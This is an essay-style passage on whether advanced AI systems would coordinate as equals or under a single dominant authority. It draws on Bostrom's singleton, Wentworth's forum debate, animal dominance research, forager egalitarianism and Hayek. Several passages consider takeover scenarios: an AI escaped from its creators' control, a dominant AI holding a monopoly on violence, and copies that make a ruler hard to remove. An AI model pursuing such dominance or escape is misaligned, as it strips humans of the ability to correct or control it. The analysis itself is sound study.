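# Whether advanced AI systems would organise themselves without central authority

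## What the question asks

Companies already run AI systems in groups. In this field, an agent is a system that pursues goals by choosing actions, and one AI model can run as many agents at once. Researchers disagree about what kind of order would arise among agents as they become more capable and numerous. Some expect them to coordinate as equals through markets, norms or agreements, with nobody in charge. Others expect a single directing mind, a chain of command, or one party strong enough to enforce its rules on the rest. The stakes are highest if AI systems, alone or together, become superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because people might then have little chance to correct whatever arrangement the systems settled into.

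Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, have debated this question directly. John Wentworth, in *Three Notions of “Power”*, expects highly capable agents to coordinate mostly without hierarchy. One commenter on the essay expects nearly the opposite, with a more or less singular AI holding a monopoly on violence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually have one decision-maker at the top. He cites the economist Robin Hanson, who modelled a race to colonise space with no one in charge and predicted that the racers would burn up the resources they were racing for. Anarchists have taken an interest too. William Gillis reviewed Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* in *No, no, no. What if we’re not doomed that way?* (2019) and said it had more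 breadth than depth.

This literature often mixes predictions with recommendations. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) favours groups of diverse agents, arguing that they would make more discoveries. It warns that a risk-averse "manager" agent at the head of a single hierarchy might suppress a wild hypothesis before the others could develop it. This is a reason to build AI groups in a certain way, but it is little evidence of how agents would organise themselves without human direction. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) predict that intelligence will grow the way a city does, and call the picture of a single titanic mind almost certainly wrong. They also urge governments to build checks and balances among AI systems, so that no concentration of intelligence regulates itself. That advice seems to fit a plural order that people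 have to construct better than one that evolves without them.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether advanced AI systems would organise themselves with or without a central authority. The report, published by Google DeepMind researchers in June 2026, considers how AI might progress from AGI (a system about as intelligent as a median human) to ASI (artificial superintelligence). One of its four routes is through what philosophers call group agency, in which many AGI agents combine into a body, such as a fully automated corporation, with beliefs and aims distinct from those of any member. Such a body could form in a decentralised way, as agents trade with one another and get the information they need from auctions and price signals. It could also form around a centre. The agents might all be copies of one base agent, and they could exchange information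 far faster than people can. According to the report, human organisations need many layers of management largely because people communicate slowly, whereas an AGI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee.

Genewein and colleagues ask when AI systems would form markets, when they would form "cybernetic collectives", and how people could influence the result. They also note that human groups gain from specialisation as well as from working in parallel, and that nobody yet knows how far a collective of near-identical language models could gain in the same way. If the gain is small, one argument for a diverse society of AI systems becomes much weaker.

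### What there is to organise

Genewein and colleagues use "ASI" for a single system that may consist of millions of instances acting in parallel. Their threshold for ASI is outperforming large groups of human experts, on the order of tens of thousands of people working for ten years on one problem. They chose it partly to avoid having to say where an individual ends and a collective begins. This is sensible for measuring capability, but it skips the difficulty in asking who rules whom, which is that "AI systems organising themselves" can refer to the parts of one system, many copies of one system, or many systems with different goals.

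Evans and colleagues report that a single reasoning model, a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, can produce something like a debate in those steps, in which distinct perspectives are questioned, checked and reconciled. Nobody trained models such as DeepSeek-R1 to do this, but the behaviour increased when developers rewarded accuracy alone. The researchers tested its effect by priming and amplifying such conversations, and they attribute the models' advantage on hard problems to it. They call the result a "society of thought". The phrase describes the text well, but the perspectives all come from one set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and it is hard to see what any of them could gain at the expense of the others. The finding therefore seems weak evidence about relations between separate systems.

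AI departs furthest from human experience in that it can be copied. An operator can duplicate a program along with its memory, start and halt duplicates at will, and let identical instances pool what they learn. Whoever makes the copy also chooses whether to carry over the weights alone, the weights and the standing instructions, or the entire conversation so far. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, asks whether seventeen instances of Anthropic's model Claude are one agent or seventeen, and whether to count by model, by instance or by shared goal. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports six coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI self: weights, instance, collective, lineage, character, and the system together with its surrounding software and situation. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, argues in *The Pando Problem* that people who talk of AI systems scheming or protecting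 their goals assume that a definite individual is doing so, an assumption they carry over from humans, where it is obvious who the individual is.

The right way to count AI systems probably depends on the purpose. A court may need to count instances, but for questions of authority, goals matter most. Economists call a group a team if its members share one goal but hold different information, and a million copies with a single goal would be a team in this sense. They would still have to settle who does what, but they would have no conflict of interest for a ruler to suppress.

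*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) supplies a usable test for distinguishing a society of AI systems from a group with a single goal. Members of a society have individualised objectives, which means that each can pursue its own objective even when doing so conflicts with the others or with the system as a whole. A programming system with a planner, an executor and a reviewer fails the test because all its agents exist to produce the code, even though they have different jobs. Lee and colleagues class it with the "hive-mind". Traders who all want profit pass because each wants it for itself. Two copies of one model could therefore belong to a society if they worked for rival clients, and two models from different companies could belong to a single team.

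Lee and colleagues also require autonomy. Conventional trading algorithms have rival objectives but execute fixed strategies, so the society consists of the firms that run them, not the algorithms. Lee and colleagues further require rules and governance, which they describe as constraints that the system or platform imposes. They do not count a population of agents on the open internet as a society if it has no shared protocol, no norms and no way to settle disputes. Anyone asking whether AI systems could produce order without a platform owner above them cannot take that requirement as a premise.

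One agent can also create all of these arrangements during a task. Evans and colleagues describe agents that copy themselves, give the copies different subtasks and recombine the results. They also imagine a perspective inside one agent's reasoning that spawns a subordinate society. Anyone making a claim about AI organisation therefore has to specify which stage of such a process they mean.

### Ranks, centres and threats

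Hierarchy is an arrangement in ranks in which higher units direct lower ones. Centralisation is the degree to which decisions are made at one point rather than by the units they affect. Large human organisations tend to have both, but a change in one need not bring a similar change in the other. If an AGI chief executive could talk to every employee, the company would become more centralised while most of its ranks disappeared. An army that gives its junior officers wide discretion becomes less centralised but keeps all its ranks.

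Authority is a recognised right to command, such as a referee has in a friendly match with hardly any power to threaten the players. Dominance is the ability to make others give way by credible threat, which a robber with a gun has without any authority. Wentworth describes dominance in terms of animal behaviour. If Bob backs down to Alice, and Carol to Bob, then in practice Carol will also back down to Alice, so the group forms a ranking. A commenter objected that backing down is only a sign of dominance, which consists of using credible threats. The commenter's definition seems better for AI systems because it does not presuppose an instinct that evolution gave to animals and that software may lack.

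Wealth is different from dominance. Wentworth contrasts Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, with a founder of Instagram. Foreign envoys made a show of submission to the emperor, who often gave them presents worth more than those they had brought. The founder ran a company of thirteen people and shared in its sale for a billion dollars. The emperor had dominance, while the founder had bargaining power, the ability to obtain things in trade. The same commenter pointed out that each can be used to get some of the other, because people can buy guns with money and take money with guns. Still, an AI system that earned most of the world's income would not rule the world for that reason alone.

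Anarchy is a condition in which no common authority can enforce rules on all parties. It can be orderly, as when traders keep their promises because they fear for their reputations. In a multipolar world, several agencies are powerful and none can overrule the rest, so relations among them are anarchic however strictly each agency governs itself. Anarchism is the political view that authority over others, above all the state's, is unjustified. Holding this view is separate from predicting anarchy among AI systems, since someone can predict it and dread it, and an anarchist can expect AI systems to build an empire.

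### Decentralised and still hierarchical

A system without a central authority can still have a hierarchy. *Against Decentralism* (Ajesiroo, 2023), an anarchist essay about blockchain projects that makes no claim about AI, uses "decentralism" for any programme that breaks up concentrations of power without a broad aversion to hierarchical outcomes. Its main example is feudal Europe. After Rome declined, no kingdom could dominate the region, and kings depended on nobles for military aid, which let the nobles hold them in check. Power was less centralised than under the empire, but serfs, in Ajesiroo's telling, were by and large no better off than under an absolute monarch.

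The essay's other example is a society made up entirely of co-operatives, mutual-aid associations and organisations that run on blockchain rules, none of which has an internal hierarchy. People with nothing to offer in return may belong to none of these bodies, and then nobody has to meet their basic needs. Ajesiroo concludes that making each organisation flat does not make the society flat, and adds that a group with no hierarchy among its members can still be hostile to everybody else.

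How much of this carries over depends on what hierarchy means. Ajesiroo equates it with domination and counts the deprivation of healthcare as an instance. On the structural definition, a person whom every co-operative ignores suffers badly but takes orders from no one, so the co-operative example shows exclusion more clearly than it shows rank. The feudal example survives on either definition, since serfs certainly had masters. (That serfs fared no better than the subjects of absolute monarchs is a historical claim which the essay asserts without evidence. The argument needs only the weaker point that they remained at the bottom.)

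A society can be decentralised even if its components are hierarchical, and for AI this may be more likely than the reverse. For example, a market of AI-run companies, each directing ten thousand obedient sub-agents, would have no central authority over the companies but a strict hierarchy within each one. An observer who studied only the market would miss those hierarchies and conclude that nobody was in charge.

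Ajesiroo does not think that structure alone can remove domination. The essay recommends "trustless" mechanisms, which let two parties deal with each other by relying on an automatic procedure instead of each other's good faith. But it grants that trust can never vanish completely, and it puts more weight on educating people not to tolerate domination. Among AI systems, the counterpart of that education would be whatever values they acquired in training, which a diagram of who is connected to whom does not show.

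### What a singleton is

Bostrom introduced the word singleton for the outcome that people usually contrast with a decentralised one. He defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency's powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and effectively controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

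The definition of a singleton restricts only the top level of a world order. A world dictatorship and a democratic world republic both qualify. A superintelligent machine could also be a singleton, and could be nearly undetectable in daily life if it only guaranteed security or a few other background conditions. Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It may contain a huge variety of independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives may decide what it does.

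Two of Bostrom's examples use the idea of an agency very broadly. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept the same basic values and together form the singleton. In the other, a moral code spreads under which followers must favour one another. Once enough agents follow it and can monitor and enforce compliance, joining is in the holdouts' own interest. The code has to be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society, so a general habit of honest dealing would not be enough.

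The moral code is hard to classify if the singleton and the rulerless order are treated as opposites. No office issues commands and no single body holds the means of force, yet every agent faces enforcement by the others. Some anarchists might recognise in it the kind of order they hope for. Bostrom can include it because he is interested in a capacity that all singletons share, the ability to solve global coordination problems such as arms races. His definition is so wide that someone told "there will be a singleton" learns almost nothing about whether anybody gives orders. Wentworth argues that norms and reputation can coordinate agents without an explicit enforcer. If such norms were strict enough and covered the world, the resulting order could satisfy Bostrom's definition.

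### Five cases

The definitions are easier to compare using specific examples, one of which is a commercial product. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, offers two versions of an orchestrator, an AI agent that gives tasks to other agents and collects their results. Osmani explains in *Claude Code Swarms* that in the simpler version, sub-agents report to a single parent and cannot talk to each other. The other version, agent teams, is experimental and off by default. According to Anthropic's documentation, one session leads the team, assigns tasks and combines the results, while teammates write to one another directly and the user can address any of them without going through the lead. Osmani adds that teammates can claim work from a shared list. But the lead keeps its role for the life of the team, and nobody can promote a teammate to replace it, according to The Prompt Shelf, a developers'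 blog.

The table compares this arrangement with a cluster of servers that elects a leader, a market with a single enforcer, the international system of states, and one AI running as a million copies.

| Case | Who sets the goals? | Who routes information? | Who can compel? | Can others replace the coordinator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator with sub-agents | The user, through the orchestrator | The orchestrator; in agent teams, teammates also write to each other | The user, who can end the session | Not from inside the group; the user can start a new one |
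| Server cluster with an elected leader | The operators | Mainly the leader | The operators | Yes, the machines elect another |
| Market under one enforcer | Each participant | Nobody in particular; prices carry it | The enforcer | Trade needs no coordinator, and participants cannot remove a secure enforcer |
| System of states | Each state | Governments, directly or through international bodies | Strong states over weaker ones; nobody over all | No coordinator stands over all states |
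| One AI as a million copies | Whoever trained and instructed the model, or the AI itself if it has escaped their control | One copy acting as a hub, or all of them directly | Whoever controls the computers, possibly the AI itself | Yes, any other copy can take over |

The orchestrator and the cluster's leader are both central to their groups, but neither has full authority, because people outside the group choose the goals and can switch everything off. Any working machine can become a cluster's leader, so losing one leader changes little, whereas an agent team depends on the particular session that heads it.

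Much of the disagreement about a market under one enforcer is about words. Wentworth describes it as a world with "one layer of dominance, but no further hierarchy beneath". A government upholds property and contracts and otherwise leaves people alone. This order is decentralised if the test is who sets goals and who routes information, but it is rule by one party if the test is who can compel others. If that rule covered the world and no one could threaten the enforcer, Bostrom would call it a singleton. Wentworth and his critics also have a substantive disagreement about whether such an enforcer would have any reason to leave the market alone.

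Anarchy and dominance can exist together, as they do among states. No authority can enforce rules on all states, yet strong states make weaker ones give way. Bostrom names the League of Nations and the United Nations as the most ambitious attempts so far at a limited form of world government, and each was founded after a world war. Neither ended anarchy in the technical sense, though both gave governments a regular place to talk.

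The million copies fit the vocabulary least well. They could be equals, any of which might temporarily coordinate the rest, while all their goals came from a single source. An observer could count them as one agent with no internal politics or as a million agents with no fixed hierarchy. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour as long as the copies want the same thing. The predictions diverge once different instructions and experiences give some copies goals that others do not share, and experiments can measure how readily that happens.

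## Whether capable agents would need dominance

Wentworth's forecast that capable agents will coordinate mostly without hierarchy depends on a claim in his 2024 essay about what dominance is for. The essay distinguishes three things that people call power. He guesses that an AI system would care about two of them and have little use for the third, dominance.

Wentworth distinguishes dominance and bargaining power, which he illustrates with the emperor Zhu Di and the founder of Instagram, from the ability to get what one actually wants. His example of that ability is Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer. During a wave of smallpox in 1774, Jesty deliberately infected his wife and children with cowpox, a much milder disease, because he knew that milkmaids who caught it were protected from smallpox for life. Edward Jenner made the method popular twenty years later. Louis XV of France died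 of smallpox the same year that Jesty protected his family. The king could not order or buy the remedy, because hardly anyone knew it and most people could not tell it from the many fakes.

Wentworth thinks that these kinds of power also differ in how many dimensions they have. Dominance has one, since it ranks everyone from top to bottom. Bargaining power is also roughly one-dimensional, at least in a big economy. With enough traders and goods, there is usually some way to move a little value between any two parties, so everything acquires a price and everyone has a budget. The ability to get what one wants has many dimensions, since a person who can prevent smallpox cannot easily turn that skill into a cure for ageing.

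His argument about dominance can be set out in four steps:

1. Dominance ranking is a device that evolved because it spares animals costly fights.
2. The device is simple, which makes it suitable for agents with little cognitive ability.
3. More capable agents have better ways to coordinate, such as trade, norms and reputation.
4. Capable agents will therefore rely on dominance very little.

Wentworth adds that people want dominance more or less for its own sake, which would explain why they keep seeking it where it no longer helps them. The argument also works only if agents who have a better method will switch to it, which he mostly leaves unstated. But a method can be better for nearly everyone and still fail if one party can gain more by threatening the rest.

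### Who would enforce the rules

The commenter tailcalled, who defined dominance by credible threats, thinks Wentworth has the matter backwards. Tailcalled argues that dominance will stay crucial however intelligent the agents become, because defence, law, taxes and public spending all depend on it. Abundant intelligence would instead make Jesty's kind of power less scarce, because the necessary insight would always be available. A society of AI systems would need some sort of monopoly on violence, which tailcalled considers basically the same as a dominance hierarchy.

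Wentworth replies first that people in small and medium-sized groups often rely on norms and reputation, without an enforcer. He suspects that these methods fail in larger groups at least partly because people can keep track of only so many acquaintances, a limit that AI systems need not share. (Whether reputation would work among AI systems also depends on other conditions, such as whether an agent can change its identity.) His second reply is that a market under one enforcer has no ranks beneath the enforcing layer. He suspects that a government that only wanted resources would settle on something like this, with moderate taxes, and that real governments do not because the people who run them crave dominance.

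Tailcalled doubts that such a government would last. If states that concentrate on dominance are stronger than other states, they will overthrow the others, and those who want dominance most will end up in charge. Wentworth answers that autocracies fall behind market economies industrially and, within a few years, militarily. Tailcalled responds that the success of market economies is partly a product of dominance, because the United States deliberately maintains its dominance over countries that put military strength before their citizens.

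Neither offers data for these historical claims. Wentworth's reply also relies on the fact that human rulers do badly when they try to run production themselves. Tailcalled says this would not hold for a dominant AI, which could "just handle everything itself" and would not need a market. If tailcalled is right, the industrial argument for leaving people alone would not apply to such an AI.

The missing step in Wentworth's argument came up when another commenter cited the abolition of slavery. The commenter thought slavery ended because paid labour and machines had become more efficient and its supporters lost heart. Tailcalled replied that it was outlawed by Britain and the northern United States, which had industrialised early and stood to gain from more expensive labour, and that states still use force to keep it abolished. The two accounts are compatible, because it may take a dominant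 party to end a form of domination even if economic change provides the reason to end it.

One participant in the discussion suggested a mechanism that would support Wentworth's argument. A ruler can usually punish only a limited number of subjects severely, and the rest obey because each fears being one of them. Subjects clever enough to coordinate on a shared understanding of the situation might all refuse together, and the threat would fail. This seems a better reason to expect dominance to weaken than the simplicity of the device, but it requires that the ruler cannot punish everyone at once. A party that controlled all the computers the others ran on could do so.

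In Tailcalled's forecast, the single dominant AI might use all the resources in the solar system. If it leaves some to others and fully protects them from each other, they mostly withdraw into their own affairs and the hierarchy ends there. If it has favourites, or tolerates aggression that does not threaten it, somebody will win the resulting fights and the hierarchy will repeat at each lower level. So the two writers agree that a single layer of enforcement is possible, but disagree about how likely an enforcer is to be that thorough and impartial.

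### Rankings among animals

Biologists have studied dominance since Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe described the pecking order of domestic fowl a century ago, and their findings support the first premise well. *The establishment and maintenance of dominance hierarchies* (Tibbetts, Pardo-Sanchez and Weise, 2022) reviews work on mammals, birds, fish and insects. Rankings in most social groups are closer to a straight line than chance would produce. Animals in stable groups generally accept their places because repeated conflict takes time and energy and risks injury. In one experiment, researchers removed the dominant queen from wasp groups, let a subordinate take over, and then returned the original queen. She regained her position in 34 of 35 trials.

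Rankings persist only partly because they spare animals from fighting. Tibbetts and colleagues describe dominant animals that evict subordinates, attack them or kill their young. They suspect that threats matter more than recorded observations indicate, because an effective threat rarely has to be carried out and is easy to miss. That fits tailcalled's definition. *Dominance relationships in a family pack of captive arctic wolves*, a study of 19 animals, gives some support to Wentworth's emphasis on backing down. The 388 aggressive interactions the researchers recorded away from food did not form a significantly linear hierarchy, but acts of submission did.

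The second premise is half right, in that a ranking can arise among very simple agents. One reason is the winner-loser effect, in which an animal that wins a fight becomes more likely to win the next, and a loser more likely to lose. *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure* (van Haeringen and Hemelrijk, 2022) describes a simulation in which agents gather and compete, and each win or loss makes another more likely. Dominance hierarchies emerged without any agent having to reason about the others. Interacting in a group also contributes. When experimenters let *Metriaclima zebra* fish meet only in pairs, about half of the resulting hierarchies were linear, compared with nearly all when the fish interacted as a group.

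Cleverer animals still have dominance hierarchies, and can use their intelligence to navigate them. Some wasps, fish and primates infer that if A beats B and B beats C, then A will probably beat C, and they use this to avoid fights they would lose. Tibbetts and colleagues conclude that brain size does not strictly limit this ability.

How hard animals compete for dominance also seems to depend more on what they stand to gain than on how clever they are. Female chimpanzees mostly take rank by seniority, while males fight for it, perhaps because a male's reproductive success depends much more on his rank. The sexes do not differ in intelligence in a way that would explain this. Savannah baboons breed at every rank and inherit their position, whereas meerkats, whose dominant females kill the offspring of subordinates, compete aggressively for theirs. If AI systems resembled animals in this respect,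 how much they gained from dominance would predict their behaviour better than their intelligence would.

### Foragers who restrain their leaders

People provide the best evidence for Wentworth's third premise, since they are the most capable agents anyone has observed and many foraging societies have had no rulers. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1993) concluded that the members of such societies create equality deliberately, since it appears in very different settings. He rejected the usual explanation that it arises by itself from ecological or social conditions. Members of these societies share an ethos that disapproves of bossiness, and together they dominate anyone who tries to lead by command, which Boehm called a reverse dominance hierarchy.

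A review of Boehm's later book in *American Scientist* describes subordinates who watch would-be dominants closely and act together aggressively to keep them in check. Boehm thought this style of politics came late in evolution. According to a passage reproduced in the P2P Foundation's *Intentional Levelling To Maintain Socio-Political Equality*, it developed only after people could punish deliberately and for moral reasons.

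Greater capability probably helped to promote equality among humans. Great apes form coalitions against dominant animals, but these are typically small and short-lived. *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* presents a mathematical model of how alliances form, and its results support the idea that larger brains promoted equality. More intelligent individuals can maintain bigger groups, notice more conflicts, attract more allies and remember who did what. Comments on Wentworth's essay suggest a similar mechanism, in which subjects clever enough to act together make a tyrant's threats useless.

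Boehm's account therefore partly supports both sides of the debate. Wentworth is right that capable agents can do without a ranking. But the foragers kept their equality by credibly threatening anyone who rose too high, so on tailcalled's definition they used a great deal of dominance, held by the group instead of a leader. An order among equal AI systems could work in the same way, with no ranks but plenty of coercion.

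The absence of a standing enforcer also did harm in at least some places, where norms and reputation prevented anyone from ruling but did not keep the peace very well. In *Reconsidering Violence in Simple Human Societies*, Knauft (1987) found that homicide rates among the Gebusi of lowland New Guinea were among the highest yet reported. He saw surprising similarities with violence in other highly decentralised and egalitarian societies, including the !Kung and the Hadza, who are often cited as examples of equality.

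Researchers also disagree about how common equality was. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, published in February 2026, notes that the main evidence for it comes from recent foraging societies, which are more equal than farming societies. The paper contrasts this with archaeological evidence from the Pacific Northwest coast, which shows signs of marked inequality and even slavery. Boehm's mechanism requires only that some human groups restrained their leaders for long periods, and that seems well established. It is less safe to assume that equality was the normal state of capable agents until farming ended it.

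### Group size and the rise of leaders

Most large societies have had leaders, and their size may be one reason. Gregory Johnson's *Organizational Structure and Scalar Stress* (1982) uses the term "scalar stress" for the difficulty of reaching decisions as a group grows. The number of possible exchanges between members grows much faster than the number of members. Johnson put the practical limit at around six parties to a decision, drawing on psychological studies of small groups. A group that outgrows this limit can split, or it can form what he called a sequential hierarchy, in which, for example, families agree among themselves, then groups of families agree, and so on upwards. Each stage works by consensus, so this kind of hierarchy need not involve anyone directing anyone else.

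Alberti (2014), in *Modeling Group Size and Scalar Stress by Logistic Regression*, tried to find the group size at which the strain becomes critical. He used records of the Hutterites, a North American religious community whose farming colonies divide when they grow too big, and estimated a threshold of 127 people, with the greatest probability of critical stress at 158. These figures are less precise than they look, because the sample consists of colonies at the moment of splitting, mostly with 130 to 200 members, and colonies just after it, mostly with 65 to 105. A threshold calculated from such data was bound to fall between the two. Alberti also mentions the Yanomama of South America, whose villages split above 200 people, and the Kayapó, whose villages reach 600 to 800 because nested social segments divide up decision-making. The limit therefore depends on how people organise themselves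 as well as on their brains.

For a long time nobody had shown how leaders relieve the strain. *From disorganised equality to efficient hierarchy* (Perret, Hart and Powers, 2020) models a mechanism. Each member of a group has a fixed amount of influence and an opinion between 0 and 1. At each step one member speaks to 30 others, and each listener's opinion moves towards the speaker's by a fraction of the distance between them. That fraction is the speaker's influence minus the listener's, with a minimum of 0.01. A leader with influence 0.75 moves a follower with influence 0.25 half of the way, while one follower moves another only a hundredth of the way. Leaders also speak more often, and with these values a leader is 81 times as likely as any given follower to speak next. Discussion continues until the opinions nearly coincide.

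In groups of up to a thousand members, those with a few leaders agreed sooner than those with none, and the advantage increased with group size. The leaders had no better information than the other members. *Being a leader or being the leader* (2019) describes a related model in which a single leader did better than several, because rival leaders kept winning over each other's followers and none gained enough to bring the group to agreement.

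Perret and colleagues then asked whether leaders and followers would evolve. They simulated 50 groups, each starting with 50 individuals, over 10,000 generations. Offspring inherited their parent's influence with small random changes. Each group produced a common good, and had less of it to share the longer it took to decide. Members whose initial opinion was close to the final decision received a bigger share, and these tended to be leaders. Hierarchy still evolved because groups with many followers and few leaders decided faster, produced more and grew larger, and a follower in such a group had more offspring than a member of a small group of equals.

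Two of the conditions that eliminated hierarchy in the simulations matter a great deal for AI. Hierarchy did not evolve when delays did little harm, and it disappeared when a speaker could reach many listeners at once. AI agents can send a message to thousands of recipients almost instantly. Genewein and colleagues observe that faster communication would let an AGI chief executive talk to every employee. According to this model, it would also reduce the need for a chief executive.

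The model's design favours leaders because equals barely persuade one another. Each moves the other's view by a hundredth of the difference between them, so a leaderless group will be slow to agree. Agents who could show each other evidence might converge much faster. The finding also supports leadership more than dominance, because the leaders are only persuasive, talkative and stubborn, and nobody in the model can compel anyone.

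Leadership may well turn into dominance later. Perret and colleagues expect leaders to use their influence to bias decisions in their own favour, until they control enough wealth to stay in power by other means. Bryden, Silverman and Powers (2022), in *Modelling transitions between egalitarian, dynamic leader and absolutist power structures*, point to technologies such as food storage and weapons, which allow one person to control large amounts of resources. *Energy, hierarchy and the origin of inequality* combines two explanations: hierarchy probably emerged because it gave the group some advantage, and probably became so unequal through coercion.

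### Whether large societies must have ranks

In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow rejected the idea that large societies need rulers. They pointed to early cities that show no clear sign of kings, and to peoples who lived under strict authority in one season and almost none in another. Critics replied that the absence of palaces is weak evidence that a city had no rulers.

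The book's examples include the prehistoric mega-sites of the Trypillia culture, in what is now Ukraine, which show why the dispute is hard to settle. *The Standard Model, the Maximalists and the Minimalists* applies Johnson's theory to them. The theory implies four levels of decision-making if 500 houses were occupied at once, and five at the highest population estimates. Archaeologists have found no material trace of such a hierarchy, and the paper considers it utterly improbable for the period. It favours a far smaller population organised through neighbourhoods. Someone who doubts Johnson's theory could instead conclude from the same ruins that a large population lived without rulers. Researchers cannot use the sites to test the theory while they rely on it to estimate how many people lived there.

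Johnson reports strong correlations between a society's size and its complexity, and *Playing the political game* cites a similar pattern at Mesa Verde in the American southwest, where evidence of hierarchy increased as settlements grew. These patterns show a tendency, which Graeber and Wengrow can accept while denying that hierarchy is necessary. Ellyson (2022), in *Applying Gregory Johnson’s Concepts of Scalar Stress to Scale and Information Thresholds*, observes that few researchers have used Johnson's models to make predictions and that the exceptions are small case studies. The evidence seems too weak to show that a large population of agents must have ranks, even if the agents are human.

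### Which human causes AI systems would share

How far any of this applies to AI depends on what produced human hierarchy. Wentworth stresses the drive for status most, and AI systems have no evolutionary history of competing for mates. They might still acquire something like this drive from training on human writing, but hierarchy could form without it. The agents in Perret's model don't want status, yet they become leaders and followers because groups that decide quickly do better. Winner-loser effects don't require the drive either. If the winner of a contest over computing power could use its gains to win the next contest, a ranking would follow.

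Among the causes that apply to humans, limited memory for acquaintances is the one AI systems could most plausibly escape. *Energy and institution size* treats it as the key reason people organise in large institutions, relying on the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's prediction that human groups average about 150 members. An AI system could keep records on millions of others. But Dunbar thought the limit came less from storing facts about people than from handling the relationships among them. A group of 150 contains 11,175 pairs, and a group of a million contains about 500 billion. More capable agents would raise the limit considerably but not remove it, especially if their numbers grew along with their abilities.

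Tibbetts and colleagues report that long periods of stability in animal groups often end with a burst of competition after the dominant individual dies. A dominant AI system that keeps backups need not die, so its group would avoid those struggles but would also lose the regular chance to replace its ruler. Perret and colleagues write that early people used large coalitions and throwing weapons to overturn the rule of the strongest. These worked because even the strongest man could be killed. A dominant AI with copies in many places would be much harder to remove, so the comparison with foragers is less reassuring than it first seems.

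Capable agents would still face scarcity. Computing power and energy are limited at any given time, and one party can accumulate them and exclude others, as with the stored food that Bryden and colleagues connect with long-term rulers. Agents could also still threaten each other, since a threat requires only that one agent can damage something another wants and show that it is willing to. Greater intelligence might make open fights rare, because both sides could predict the winner and the weaker could give way at once. Biologists still use the term dominance for wasps with an established queen, which already behave much like this.

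## Whether one mind could direct everything

An AI system that could make all others obey it would still have to decide what they should do. Economists have argued for a century about whether anyone could make such decisions well for a whole economy. Ludwig von Mises began the dispute in 1920 by arguing that a socialist state could not plan rationally. If the state owned every mine and machine, nobody would trade them, so they would have no market prices and planners could not compare the costs of using them in different ways. Oskar Lange answered that a planning board could set prices itself, raising them when there were shortages and lowering them when there were surpluses.

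Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, shifted the argument from calculation to knowledge. Finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic for a mind that knew all the resources, techniques and preferences in a society, but Hayek held that no single mind has this information or ever could. It exists as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory fragments. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and somebody in a factory knows which machine is idle. Such facts change daily, and they drop out of the statistics that a central authority would have to use, because statisticians lump together goods that differ in location or quality. Much practical knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people can use it without being able to put it into words.

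Prices let people coordinate without pooling what they know. If a source of tin fails, or someone finds a new use for the metal, its price goes up and users everywhere economise. Hardly any of them need to know the cause, and nobody has to issue an order.

Hayek wrote that one mind with all the information might just conceivably reach the same result as the market, though it would have to give each scarce resource a number, much like a price, to use in its calculations. His test for choosing between central direction and the market was whether it is easier to give one authority all the dispersed knowledge or to give each individual the extra information needed to fit in with everyone else. The answer may be different for AI systems than it was for human officials in 1945.

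### Why a cleverer planner might still fail

William Gillis, the anarchist who reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, argues that if no central planner can do something better than independent actors, a few orders of magnitude more processing power will not change that. He says a "superintelligent Stalin" could not allocate resources to satisfy perfectly the desires of billions of complex brains, just as it could not crack certain encryption problems. He complains that thought experiments about AI often assume that P = NP, meaning that a computer can quickly solve any problem whose answers it can quickly check. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP.

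The comparison with encryption seems too strong, because decrypting a message requires exactly the right key, while a distribution of food can be slightly wrong and still feed nearly everyone.

In Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that more computing power would make a central planner better at predicting the economy but would also make the economy harder to predict. He expects millions of AI agents to take part in the economy, each having to allow for the others' decisions. He also quotes Tupy and Boettke, two other critics of AI planning. They say that prices arise as entrepreneurs bid for scarce resources and test their guesses about what people will want, so a computer cannot simply collect prices as facts.

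Tabarrok gives a good reason to doubt that a planner could out-predict a market of equally capable AIs, since it could not simulate them all. But he takes for granted that no AI will be far ahead of the rest. An AI that had outgrown the others, or replaced them with its own copies, would face a simpler economy, because it could set or foresee much of what the other agents did.

In a reply to a comment on his essay about power, Wentworth argues that markets scale very well when a production process can be broken into standard intermediate goods that buyers can check, because prices then carry the information and incentives people need. Hierarchies, he says, have almost no built-in way of passing the right information between their members. He thinks the limited attention of top executives usually holds back companies beyond a very small size.

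An AI might have enough attention to track everything in a company. Wentworth anticipated this and replied that he would still not expect a hierarchy, because such an AI could do all the work without other agents. This is consistent with his forecast, but an economy in which one mind does all the work is as centralised as possible. His claim that hierarchies are limited by the attention of those at the top is therefore a reason to expect decentralisation only if no AI has enough attention to overcome that limit.

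### A headquarters and two managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, accept that dispersed knowledge used to favour local decisions, but argue that AI is removing the reasons for this. Their model has a headquarters and two managers, who might each run a branch of a café chain. The three parties first agree whether the headquarters will own both branches (central ownership) or each manager will own one (local ownership). Everyone then invests effort, for example in learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify this effort in advance, so each party's incentive to put it in depends on what it expects to get when they divide the proceeds.

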